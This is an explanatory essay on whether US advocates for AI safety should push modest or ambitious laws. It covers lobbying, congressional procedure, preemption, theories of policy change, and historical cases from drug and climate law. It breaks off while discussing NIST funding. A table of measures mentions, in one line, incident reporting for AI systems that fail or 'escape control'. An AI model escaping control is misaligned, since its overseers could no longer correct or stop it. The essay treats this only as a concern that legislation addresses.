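# Modest and ambitious legislative strategies in AI safety policy

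## The choice, and how a bill becomes a law that lasts

People who want law to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about which laws to ask for. In the United States, their proposals range from modest to ambitious. A modest measure funds research, studies a problem or sets voluntary standards, without placing binding safety duties on the companies that build AI. An ambitious measure places such duties on the developers of the most capable models, for example through mandatory audits, licences or a power to stop a release. Transparency laws fall in between because they require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but don't prescribe how safe a model must be.

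The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group, lobbied Congress for binding rules. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, answered in writing the frequent objection that CAIP should back bills with a better chance of passing that year. The bills usually suggested would fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes mostly voluntary technical standards, or the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed shared pool of computing and data for academic researchers. Green-Lowe replied that CAIP already backed about a dozen such bills and that he expected them to pass once Congress turned its attention to AI. He wrote that other groups were better placed to promote them, while very few besides CAIP would argue openly for mandatory standards.

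CAIP's conduct fits that answer. Its list of endorsements includes the CREATE AI Act of 2023, which would establish NAIRR, along with the remark that "every step forward is valuable". *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) reports that in November 2024 CAIP organised a letter in which twelve organisations asked for bipartisan bills on safety research and NIST standards. CAIP also signed a May 2025 letter to the House, which Public Knowledge (2025) posted, asking for full funding of NIST. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups Green-Lowe had named as specialists in the moderate bills, signed it too. The two organisations agreed that NIST should be funded but differed over where advocates should spend additional time.

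But not everyone who supports NIST funding shares their goal. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) counted more than 90 groups supporting the agency's budget request, including OpenAI, the civil liberties group ACLU and the software company Palantir. A developer can sign such a request without giving anything up.

### The range of measures

The table below lists the main kinds of measure, roughly from weakest to strongest. Most of the examples come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of the bills and drafts awaiting the Congress that convenes in January 2027. The Utah example comes from Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

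| Measure | What it makes a developer do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Nothing | The CREATE AI Act, for NAIRR |
| Voluntary standards | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to follow them | The Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would write standards for the secure use of AI agents |
| Disclosure | Publish its safety protocols | A Utah bill that Rep. Doug Fiefia withdrew in 2026 and plans to bring back |
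| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities promptly when a system fails or escapes control | Sen. Maria Cantwell's policy framework |
| Independent audits | Let outsiders assess its models and safeguards | The FRONTIER Act |
| Liability | Pay for harm after it happens | The AI Agent Accountability Act, for hacking by AI agents |
| Licensing | Get permission before it releases a model | CAIP's model law, under which a federal office could block a release after an unsatisfactory audit |
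| Power to stop a model | Suspend development or use on a government order | The FRONTIER Act; the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Ban | Never build the system | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

Research funding and voluntary standards are modest measures, disclosure and incident reporting make up a transparency law, and audits and all stronger measures are ambitious. This ranking is approximate, because a severe power may have a high threshold for use. CAIP's model law would let private groups sue over an AI disaster, but only after it caused at least $1 billion in tangible damage. The FRONTIER Act's stop order requires the Secretary of Commerce to find "imminent catastrophic risk."

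Bills also combine several measures. The FRONTIER Act contains incident reporting, audits and the stop order, and it applies its heaviest routine duties to the fewest companies. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, only "very large frontier developers" would face ongoing assessments by licensed verifiers. The ban also includes a licensing scheme. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a permanent prohibition on superintelligent systems and a pause on other advanced development until a new regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models.

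"Modest" can mean narrow in scope, weak in duty or likely to pass, and treating these as one property leads to mistakes. A 2024 bill that Green-Lowe calls the Nucleic Acid Screening Act would have spent $5 million on know-your-customer protocols for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, to hinder a terrorist who uses AI to design a weapon and then orders the sequence by post. The bill addressed one hazard, imposed no duties on AI developers and caused little controversy. It did not pass, and CAIP was the only organisation its sponsor could list as an endorser. Green-Lowe attributes such failures mainly to a distracted Congress that enacted almost nothing. One bill in one poor session is limited evidence about the prospects of weak bills in general, but it shows that a bill that demands little can still fail.

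A bill with a narrow scope can also impose strict duties. CAIP's model law would apply only to the most advanced general-purpose systems and to the chips and large data centres behind them, but it would let a government office keep a product off the market.

### From introduction to money

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual path of a federal bill. A member of the House or Senate introduces the bill, which then goes to the committee that handles its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, so many bills stop at this first stage, when the chair chooses which to take up. A chosen bill may get a hearing. It then needs a markup, the meeting at which committee members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

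Leaders of the majority party largely control what reaches the House floor. A bill there can pass by a simple majority under terms set for that bill, or by two-thirds under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments. Passage is harder in the Senate because a simple majority cannot end debate on an ordinary bill, so opponents can hold it up indefinitely with a filibuster. Ending debate takes three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes, and supporters often need that number just to bring the bill up. Both chambers must then agree on identical text. The President has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it, and only a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a veto. A bill that has not finished this process within its two-year Congress dies, and its sponsors have to start again.

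*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 of 100 Senate seats and a House margin of at least 259 to 173 in the incoming Congress. Even if every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. It would then need either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes for a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

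These rules give the modest side its best procedural argument, since a bill has to be acceptable to members of both parties. But both parties' members sometimes accept strong provisions. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a tracking page for the bill, lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of a text that includes the power to suspend a model. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 and is still far from having the support of 60 senators.

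A programme signed into law still needs money. Federal spending of the kind that NIST and NAIRR depend on takes two steps, as Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*. An authorisation gives an agency the legal authority to run a programme, and an appropriation lets it spend money from the Treasury, usually for a limited period. Congress may authorise a programme and then give it less than the authorised amount, or nothing, even if the authorising law sets a minimum. An agency without money for one programme ordinarily cannot take it from another. Its legal duties remain in force, so an office can have statutory obligations and no staff to carry them out.

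Congress also sometimes funds a programme that has no current authorisation, and the appropriation itself then serves as the legal basis. An agency can therefore get money for AI work without any AI act, but it can lose that money in the next spending bill.

The CREATE AI Act shows how little a successful authorisation might deliver. When its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, they named no funding level and added a section allowing NAIRR to accept donations, according to CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). They hoped that companies and agencies would contribute cloud computing, datasets and models. Enacting that version would have established NAIRR without settling where its funding and computing resources would come from.

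This also complicates an argument for the ambitious strategy. Green-Lowe concentrated on Congress partly because its decisions last. A new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but Congress very rarely repeals its own laws. Congress can, however, keep a law in force while withholding the money needed to carry it out.

Advocates who cannot get floor time for their own bill try to attach it to one that is likely to pass anyway. Green-Lowe counted two such must-pass bills a year, the general appropriations bill and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), Congress had enacted a defence authorisation for 64 consecutive fiscal years by fiscal 2025, and members frequently use it to carry legislation from unrelated committees. *Can Congress' 'Most Successful Bill'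 Fix the Legislative Branch?* (Chuzi, 2020) notes that the Constitution does not require the NDAA to fund the military, and that its must-pass status is a matter of habit. In Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025), Adam Kovacevich, the head of a technology lobbying group, said members with AI bills saw that year's act as "the last train leaving the station".

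Several congressional offices invited CAIP to submit proposals for the fiscal 2026 defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026, members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the next National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). A measure attached to the NDAA doesn't need to win 60 Senate votes on its own, though the negotiators who merge the House and Senate versions can drop it. The NDAA also appropriates no money, despite its long funding tables, so an AI office created there would need funding from another bill.

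### States, floors and ceilings

State legislatures have been much busier. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* put the 2026 figure at 1,346 bills across 48 states, with part of the year still to run. The totals cover every kind of AI bill, so they are a poor guide to how many concern catastrophic risk. But this volume of legislation is why both sides of the strategy dispute care about the states. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy. The trade association's president, Matt Schruers, sees conflicting definitions and compliance costs, and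 wants a harmonised national approach.

Congress can settle the matter through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, while a federal ceiling bars stricter ones. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor. State water rules may not be weaker than the federal pollution standard, but they may be stricter, and many are. Buzbee (2007) argues in *Asymmetrical Regulation* that floors and ceilings affect institutions in fundamentally different ways, although they look like two sides of one power.

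Whether a federal law sets a floor or a ceiling for state laws matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to pass a weak law now and a stronger one later. Any state can go beyond a floor, but only Congress can raise a ceiling, by the route just described. A weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws could also leave developers with fewer duties than they had before. A few words in the bill determine whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 its Democratic co-author, Rep. Lori Trahan, published an outline that changed the same clause to a floor.

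### Political capital and the Overton window

Political capital is the limited stock of goodwill, attention and favours that a politician or advocacy group can use for one cause or another. Green-Lowe uses it to explain why endorsements matter even for dull bills. He argues that when no outside group speaks up for a bill, members of Congress conclude that experts do not consider the risk important, and save their capital for something else. Advocates run short too. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress, and it ceased most of its operations in June 2025 for lack of funding.

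The dispute between modest and ambitious strategies depends partly on whether a modest bill adds to political capital or depletes it. Passing one may bring allies and a reputation for getting things done, but it may also use up the one occasion on which a committee was willing to deal with AI.

The Overton window is the range of proposals that politicians are willing to discuss seriously at a given time. In May 2025 Green-Lowe placed any binding requirement on American developers at its very edge. He reported that congressional staff would discuss mandatory audits with him, but that they responded to talk of a ban or a pause with blank stares and quickly ended the meeting. In September 2026 Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced their proposed ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that Sanders saw an audience for far more aggressive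 policy.

A single bill is weak evidence that the range of politically acceptable policies has widened, since any legislator can introduce one. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) provides better evidence. Its list of leading federal proposals includes mandatory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models. However, the article found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final law.

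### Four tests for a law

The first test of any proposal is whether it passed, which is also the easiest thing to check. The result should be judged in the context of the legislative session. A bill's failure in a Congress where nearly everything failed is weak evidence about its merits, and a rider on a defence act may have passed because the act did.

The second test of durability is whether the law's funding and obligations survived, since a law can lose either without being repealed. Appropriators can withhold funds, and a legislature can postpone or amend an obligation before it takes effect.

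The third is whether the law changed conduct, compared with what companies were doing anyway. Some developers already hire outside evaluators voluntarily, though Green-Lowe complains that these evaluators often see only a preview version of the model and have to rush. An audit law deserves credit for the access and time it adds, but not for audits that would have happened without it.

The last test is whether the law made the next one easier or harder to pass. The stepwise strategy depends on its becoming easier. A first law can train officials and collect information that a stronger law would need. Green-Lowe makes this argument for his own model law, under which the government would begin tracking chips and data centres and hire the analysts that any later pause would require. But a first law can also bar states from passing stricter ones, or persuade legislators that they have dealt with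 the problem. This test is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what the same legislature would have done if the first law had not passed.

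## Before AI: what research on other laws says about small and large reforms

Political scientists have studied how one law affects the next by comparing how laws in fields other than AI came about and following those laws for years after enactment. Both sides of the AI dispute can find support in this work, though usually with conditions.

### Four accounts of how policy changes

Charles Lindblom's *The science of "muddling" through* (1959) is the classic defence of small steps. Lindblom imagined an administrator in charge of inflation policy. In theory, the administrator would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy against them. Lindblom argued that this works only for very simple problems, because nobody can compare so many values and outcomes at once. Real officials compare a few options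 that differ slightly from current policy, pick one, watch what happens and adjust. The great virtue of this method is that officials can correct their errors. A small change resembles something they have already tried, so they can predict its effects fairly well, and if they are wrong they can usually repair the damage.

Twenty years later, in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom added that small changes provoke less opposition than large ones, and that a quick series of them can move policy further than a big reform that comes once in a generation. The stepwise strategy for AI rests on much the same idea. But it depends on the steps following one another quickly, and a legislature may not return to a subject for decades.

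John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain the long gaps. Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about health and transport policy over four years. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. A disaster or a worrying statistic draws attention to a problem. Specialists refine their proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. Elections and shifts in public mood change who governs and what they want. A large change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a receptive government coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window closes quickly, because attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the matter.

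Kingdon found that legislators tended to take up ideas that specialists had already made familiar, through a process he called "softening up". On this account, advocates have good reason to draft ambitious AI bills early, and can sensibly spend years on a bill that has no chance of passing. But Kingdon also described spillovers, in which a first success sets a precedent and leaves behind a winning coalition that looks for its next cause. A modest AI law could start a spillover too, unless passing it used up the limited time in which legislators were willing to act on the issue.

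Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones traced policy issues over decades for *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), and found long periods of near stability broken by bursts of rapid change. In the quiet periods, a small circle of agencies, committees and specialists runs a policy, and a favourable public image keeps outsiders away. Civilian nuclear power was a leading example. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, the industry and one joint committee of Congress controlled the policy, and most press coverage was positive. Critics later drew public attention to the dangers and took their case to courts, state governments and other congressional committees. Each new forum attracted more critical attention, which brought in further forums, until the original group lost control.

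If Baumgartner and Jones are right, steady pressure may produce no visible change for years and then a great deal at once. During a quiet period, a campaigner cannot easily tell a failing campaign from one that is about to succeed. Their account also makes the states more than a second-best option, because a side that loses in Washington can try again in state legislatures. A federal ceiling on state AI law would close off many of those legislatures at the same time.

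Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) examines how laws reshape the politics that produced them, drawing on research on welfare states and other policies. A programme can give its recipients money and a reason to organise to defend it, give officials budgets and expertise, and lead households and firms to make commitments, such as careers or investments, that would be hard to undo. Political scientists call these effects policy feedback. Pierson did not claim that every programme produces them. Much depends on design, including whether people notice a benefit and can trace it to the government.

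The stepwise strategy depends most on policy feedback, so it matters who will defend a first law. Universities that use NAIRR's shared computing would have a reason to protect its budget, but no particular reason to ask for audits of the most capable models. Officials who collect incident reports might be better allies for a later safety law, since they would know what the reports leave out.

### Which laws last

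Haselswerdt (2014), in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, notes that a later government may repeal or amend a programme, underfund it, or expand it beyond what its creators planned. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied which significant laws Congress later amended and found that those written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. They related the probability of amendment to political conditions at enactment, especially divided party control of government and ideological disagreement between the House and Senate, and also accounted for later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law itself.

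That result goes against the intuition that a broad compromise makes a law safe. Maltzman and Shipan attribute it to a unified coalition's ability to write the law it wants and protect it from later change. Their idea of durability needs careful interpretation, though, because amendments can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. For an advocate who accepts a weak law in the hope of building on it, a high chance of amendment is good if the next Congress is friendly and bad if it is hostile.

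Other research follows individual programmes instead of whole laws. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) examined the history of every federal domestic programme that Congress created between 1971 and 2003, separating the programmes that ended from those that Congress restructured. Both outcomes were common, and funding also changed significantly. The main predictor was political turnover. A Congress is most likely to transform, end or cut a programme when its partisan make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that created the programme.

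Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to reforms, said in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that a programme has a four to five per cent chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. He was citing a study by Berry and colleagues. If the risk stays at that level, between a third and two-fifths of programmes will have changed or ended within a decade. Patashnik thinks people believe programmes last forever because they look at survivors such as Social Security and forget the dull ones that disappeared. His figure qualifies Green-Lowe's argument that acts of Congress last.

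Agencies may not become steadily safer as they age, either. *Political Learning from Rare Events* uses a formal model to challenge Anthony Downs's 1967 proposal that older government bureaus are less likely to be closed. In the model, politicians are unsure whether an agency is worth keeping, and because closing it is costly and hard to reverse, they wait until they have learned something about it. The risk of closure is therefore low at first, rises as they learn, and falls again for agencies that survive the scrutiny. A new AI office that gets through its first budget may not yet have reached the period when closure is most likely.

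Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines why some reforms last and others unravel. It covers reforms that served a broad public at the expense of organised interests, which is also how supporters of AI safety law describe their aim. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. But it left the congressional tax committees with their old powers and interest groups with their old reasons to lobby, and Congress gradually added new breaks. A 1996 farm law replaced payments tied to crop prices with payments that were set in advance and meant to decline. When prices fell, Congress sent farmers emergency money, and in 2002 it restored payments tied to prices.

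Airline deregulation lasted much better. The 1978 act freed airlines to set fares and choose routes, and it led to the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected the established carriers. New airlines entered the market and old ones rebuilt their networks around hubs. After a few years, no agency was left to restore the old system, and many companies would have lost money if it had returned.

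Patashnik concluded from such cases that reforms last mainly when they break up the institutions through which opponents could undo them and lead companies or other groups to invest on the assumption that they will stay. A reform's popularity when it passes tends to matter much less. By these criteria, a voluntary AI standard looks fragile, because developers can ignore it and need not invest in it. A binding audit law would prompt more investment, since developers would hire compliance staff and auditors would build businesses. But if developers expect the law to be repealed, it might prompt little of this investment, and a delay before its duties begin gives them time to lobby instead of preparing.

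### A weak drug law and the stronger one that followed

American food and drug law is a natural test of the stepwise strategy because Congress passed a weak national law first and a much stronger one later. Reformers promoted about a hundred bills over a quarter century before Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. The act banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded food and drugs and required manufacturers to list certain dangerous ingredients, such as morphine and alcohol, on the label. It did not require them to show that a medicine was safe before selling it.

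In 1911, in a case about a supposed cancer treatment, the Supreme Court held that the ban on misbranding covered false statements about a medicine's contents but not false claims that it could cure a disease. Congress amended the law the next year to ban fraudulent claims of a cure. But prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to deceive, so a quack who claimed to believe in his product could often escape conviction. The amendment was a small correction of the kind Lindblom described, and it did not work well.

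In 1933, officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), successor to the bureau that had enforced the 1906 act, helped draft a replacement for that act. They also assembled an exhibition of harmful products that were still legal, which journalists called the "Chamber of Horrors". Medicine makers, advertisers and the newspapers that sold them space fought the bill. Successive versions failed over the next few years, partly because of a dispute over which agency should police advertising.

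In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a useful new drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company tested the mixture for flavour and appearance but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA staff traced and recovered most of the remaining supply. They could legally seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol; selling it as a "solution" would have broken no federal law.

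Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. The act required manufacturers to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, and the FDA could keep the drug off the market if the evidence was inadequate. The original reform bill had not included this requirement, so the disaster strengthened the pending legislation as well as helping it pass.

The case supports part of the stepwise argument. The 1906 act created a body of officials who knew exactly where the law failed, had a draft ready, and could trace the poison and explain it to Congress. The history closely fits Kingdon's idea of a prepared proposal meeting a sudden problem. But the strong law took another 32 years, and incremental improvement did not produce it. The 1906 act may have made matters worse for a time by reassuring the public that medicines were under federal control, though there is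 no way to check. Congress did not require proof that new medicines worked until 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States.

### Climate law and the claim that spending defends itself

On climate policy, Congress first tried an ambitious binding law and then turned to subsidies. In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and require companies to hold tradable permits for them. The cap would have lowered emissions from covered sources to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020. To win votes, the sponsors agreed to give away most of the early permits. They also agreed to suspend state cap-and-trade schemes for six years.

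The Senate never voted on the bill to cap emissions. Its Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010, when they could not find 60 votes. Many environmental groups had used their best opportunity in years on a single bill, and they did not get a comparable one for over a decade. Advocates of modest measures fear this outcome. But a weaker cap might not have passed either, because the sponsors had already made large concessions and most Republican senators opposed any cap.

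The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 instead offered tax credits and other subsidies for clean electricity, electric cars, batteries and similar goods. Senate Democrats put its energy and climate spending at about $369 billion. They passed it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass tax and spending measures without facing a filibuster. No Republican in either chamber voted for it. Supporters nevertheless expected it to last, because they planned to rely on the policy feedback Pierson describes. Companies were soon building factories in Republican districts, whose representatives would then have jobs to protect.

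Three years after passing the Inflation Reduction Act, Congress removed a large part of it. The budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 ended the tax credits for electric cars after September and the main credits for home energy improvements after December. To qualify for credits, new wind and solar projects had to begin construction within a year or enter service by the end of 2027. Congress also postponed a fee on methane emissions from oil and gas operations until 2034. No company had yet paid it. Credits for nuclear power, carbon capture, grid batteries and much clean-energy manufacturing survived, some with new restrictions.

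More than a dozen House Republicans had publicly asked their leaders to protect the energy credits, but only two House Republicans voted against the final act. Local factories gave members a reason to negotiate over details and deadlines, but for nearly all of them, loyalty to a party bill that also cut taxes mattered more.

The pattern of cuts partly fits Patashnik's conditions. Someone who has already bought an electric car gains nothing from the next buyer's credit and has little reason to defend it, whereas the owner of a nuclear plant benefits every year. But the wind and solar industries had invested heavily and still lost most of their future support, though they secured protection for projects already under way. Berry and colleagues' work explains this loss better, since a Republican Congress had inherited a programme that no Republican had supported. The episode fits less well with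 Maltzman and Shipan's finding, because one party had controlled both chambers and the presidency in 2022. However, that party had no votes to spare in the Senate, so its coalition was unified but not strong.

Procedure also mattered. Democrats used reconciliation to pass the subsidies with a simple majority, and Republicans used it to remove them. A regulatory law usually needs 60 Senate votes to pass and 60 to repeal, so it is harder to enact and to undo. The difficulty of repeal is a point in favour of the ambitious strategy that a count of enacted bills would miss. The comparison is limited because the emissions cap never passed, and nobody can say how well it would have survived a hostile president or the courts.

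### Does a radical campaign help the moderates?

Ambitious campaigners sometimes claim that even if their own bill fails, it makes milder bills look reasonable. The research on this claim is about protest movements. In 1984 Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the way radicals help or harm moderates in the same movement. According to Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest, he concluded that during the American civil rights movement of the 1960s, white donors gave more money to moderate black organisations as more radical ones became prominent. But a radical group could also damage moderates by making the whole cause look unreasonable, and it is rarely clear from historical cases which happened. Activists may turn to extreme methods because the moderates are already winning support, in which case the radicals did not cause the moderates' success.

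Experiments avoid that problem. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two of them online with 2,772 participants. Each person read about two organisations in the same movement. Everyone read the same description of the moderate organisation, but the researchers varied the other organisation's demands and tactics separately to test which affected support for the moderate one.

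In the animal rights experiment, the radical demand was an end to eating animals, and the radical tactics included blocking traffic and pouring blood over delivery trucks. In the climate experiment, the radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, while the moderate demand was to phase them out of cars and buildings over 15 years. The radical tactics were damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

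Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate organisation from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a longer scale in the second. Both gains equal about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small. Participants saw the moderate organisation as less extreme by contrast, and they identified with it more. Radical demands alone had no detectable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

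In the animal rights study, radical demands greatly reduced support for the group that made them. Average support for the group was 4.46 when its demand was moderate and 2.53 when its demand was radical.

Those results give little reason to expect that proposing a ban on superintelligence will make a transparency law easier to pass. Simpson and colleagues found an effect only for radical tactics, and a lobbyist or senator who asks for a ban makes a radical demand but uses conventional tactics. The researchers suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to their stated aims. Legislators, unlike most of the public, compare the texts of bills as part of their job, so a strong bill might still make a milder one look acceptable to them, but the experiments did not test this.

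A real campaign also provides evidence. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25 motorway around London by climbing its gantries. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) examines the campaign's effect on support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. According to Social Change Lab's earlier account of the work, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,741 people before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. The share who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Support also tended to rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more. Each additional point of awareness was associated with an extra 0.09 points of support.

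Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, because most people had already heard of Just Stop Oil. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that the protests added about 0.02 points to average support, roughly a third of the total increase of 0.06. The UN climate conference took place at the same time and may account for some of the rest. Social Change Lab found no link between greater awareness of Just Stop Oil and greater support for climate policies, which matters more to someone trying to pass a law. The relationship was slightly negative but not statistically significant.

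Other experiments are less encouraging. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports a preregistered experiment in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, those who read about extreme actions were less willing to join the movement and less supportive of the activists and of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These effects were larger for more extreme actions, and the moderate group did not benefit.

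Smaller studies give mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports one experiment in Britain with 485 people and another in the United States with 455. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment but instead lowered support for the radicals in the American one. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not against the wider climate movement. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff had earlier run six experiments on causes from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Extreme protest made people identify less with the movement, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Activist's Dilemma*.

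The benefit to moderates therefore seems to be small or nonexistent. The French study deserves considerable weight because of its size and sample, although it is a preprint. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive result, since participants read about the radical group just before the moderate one and could hardly avoid comparing them. They also warn that opponents may persuade the public that the two groups are the same. AI developers who oppose a transparency bill could try this by presenting the bill as the first stage of a ban.

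A radical group can still influence which issues politicians have to take a position on. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) analysed British newspaper coverage and public opinion over Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign. The group drew far more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but the articles more often fell under civil unrest or crime than under climate change. The campaign did not turn the public against the government's Net Zero policies. Berglund and colleagues judge that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent". The campaign's clearer gain was to make new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue, so that politicians had to take a public position on them.

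### Where AI differs

Lindblom's method requires enough time between steps to see what the last one did. Congress passed the second national drug law 32 years after the first, and medicines changed slowly enough that the second law addressed much the same problem. AI developers replace their most capable models within months, so a stepwise plan that needs a new act of Congress for each step could fall further behind with every model. Rapid change also causes trouble for ambitious laws, because a detailed statute might fix its audit methods or computing thresholds around current systems and then wait years for an amendment. The 1938 drug act avoided some of this by letting an agency judge each new product, and an AI law that let an agency update its technical rules could do the same. But such a law would also give more discretion to the agency's leaders, whom a hostile president can replace.

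The small number of frontier developers could both hinder and help AI legislation. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member has a noticeable stake in the outcome. A few AI companies can coordinate against a law that would cost them money, while the people it protects are numerous and mostly unaware of it. But an AI regulator would also find it far easier to keep track of the companies it oversees than a drug regulator that had to deal with thousands of manufacturers. One company's decision to comply early could also matter a great deal, because that company would then have a reason to want the same costs imposed on its rivals. Patashnik associated this kind of investment with lasting reforms.

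The pattern of a strong law following a disaster is the hardest to apply to AI. Congress could respond to the 1937 poisonings because the harm had ended. Some advocates of binding AI rules fear accidents or misuse from which society might not recover. If they are right, preparing a bill and waiting for a catastrophe to win it support could fail when the law is most needed. A smaller shock might make it possible to pass the bill in time, as the AI security incidents of 2026 possibly did. Historical research can show that such warnings have moved legislators before, but it cannot establish that AI will produce one before it causes irreversible harm.

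## 2020 to 2024 in Congress: research funding, licensing proposals, and a session that enacted neither

Congress's first AI laws were modest measures passed as small parts of much larger acts. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 began as a bill by Reps. Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Democrat, and Frank Lucas, a Republican, according to AI Law Wiki's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*. The House added it to its version of that year's defence authorisation act, and negotiators kept it in the final text although the Senate's version had no equivalent. President Trump vetoed the defence act because he objected to renaming military bases and wanted Congress to repeal Section 230, which shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode the veto on New Year's Day 2021, as CRA's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer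 to Passage* (2020) records. The AI provisions therefore became law over a veto without anyone having assembled a two-thirds majority for AI policy.

The *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), reproduced in AGORA, places almost all of its duties on the government. It created a coordinating office in the White House, an advisory committee and a network of research institutes. It gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and it set up a twelve-member task force to plan NAIRR, a shared research computing resource. NIST published its framework in January 2023. That month the task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years, and members of Congress then wrote the CREATE AI Act to establish it. The stepwise strategy had worked up to that point, because a small law had led to the design for a larger one.

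In 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act directed NIST to continue its AI work and let the agency hire up to 15 specialists on special pay terms. According to *The National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a Congressional Research Service report (Sargent, 2022), the act appropriated about $50 billion for the semiconductor industry, money that agencies could spend without another vote. The act only authorised funding for NIST's own laboratories, so their budgets depended on later spending bills.

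### What Congress authorised for NIST and what it provided

Congress authorised generous sums for NIST. The 2020 act allowed about $390 million over five years for NIST's AI work, with the annual amount rising from $64 million in fiscal 2021 to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025. The CHIPS and Science Act allowed NIST's total budget to grow from $1.23 billion in fiscal 2022 to $2.28 billion in fiscal 2027.

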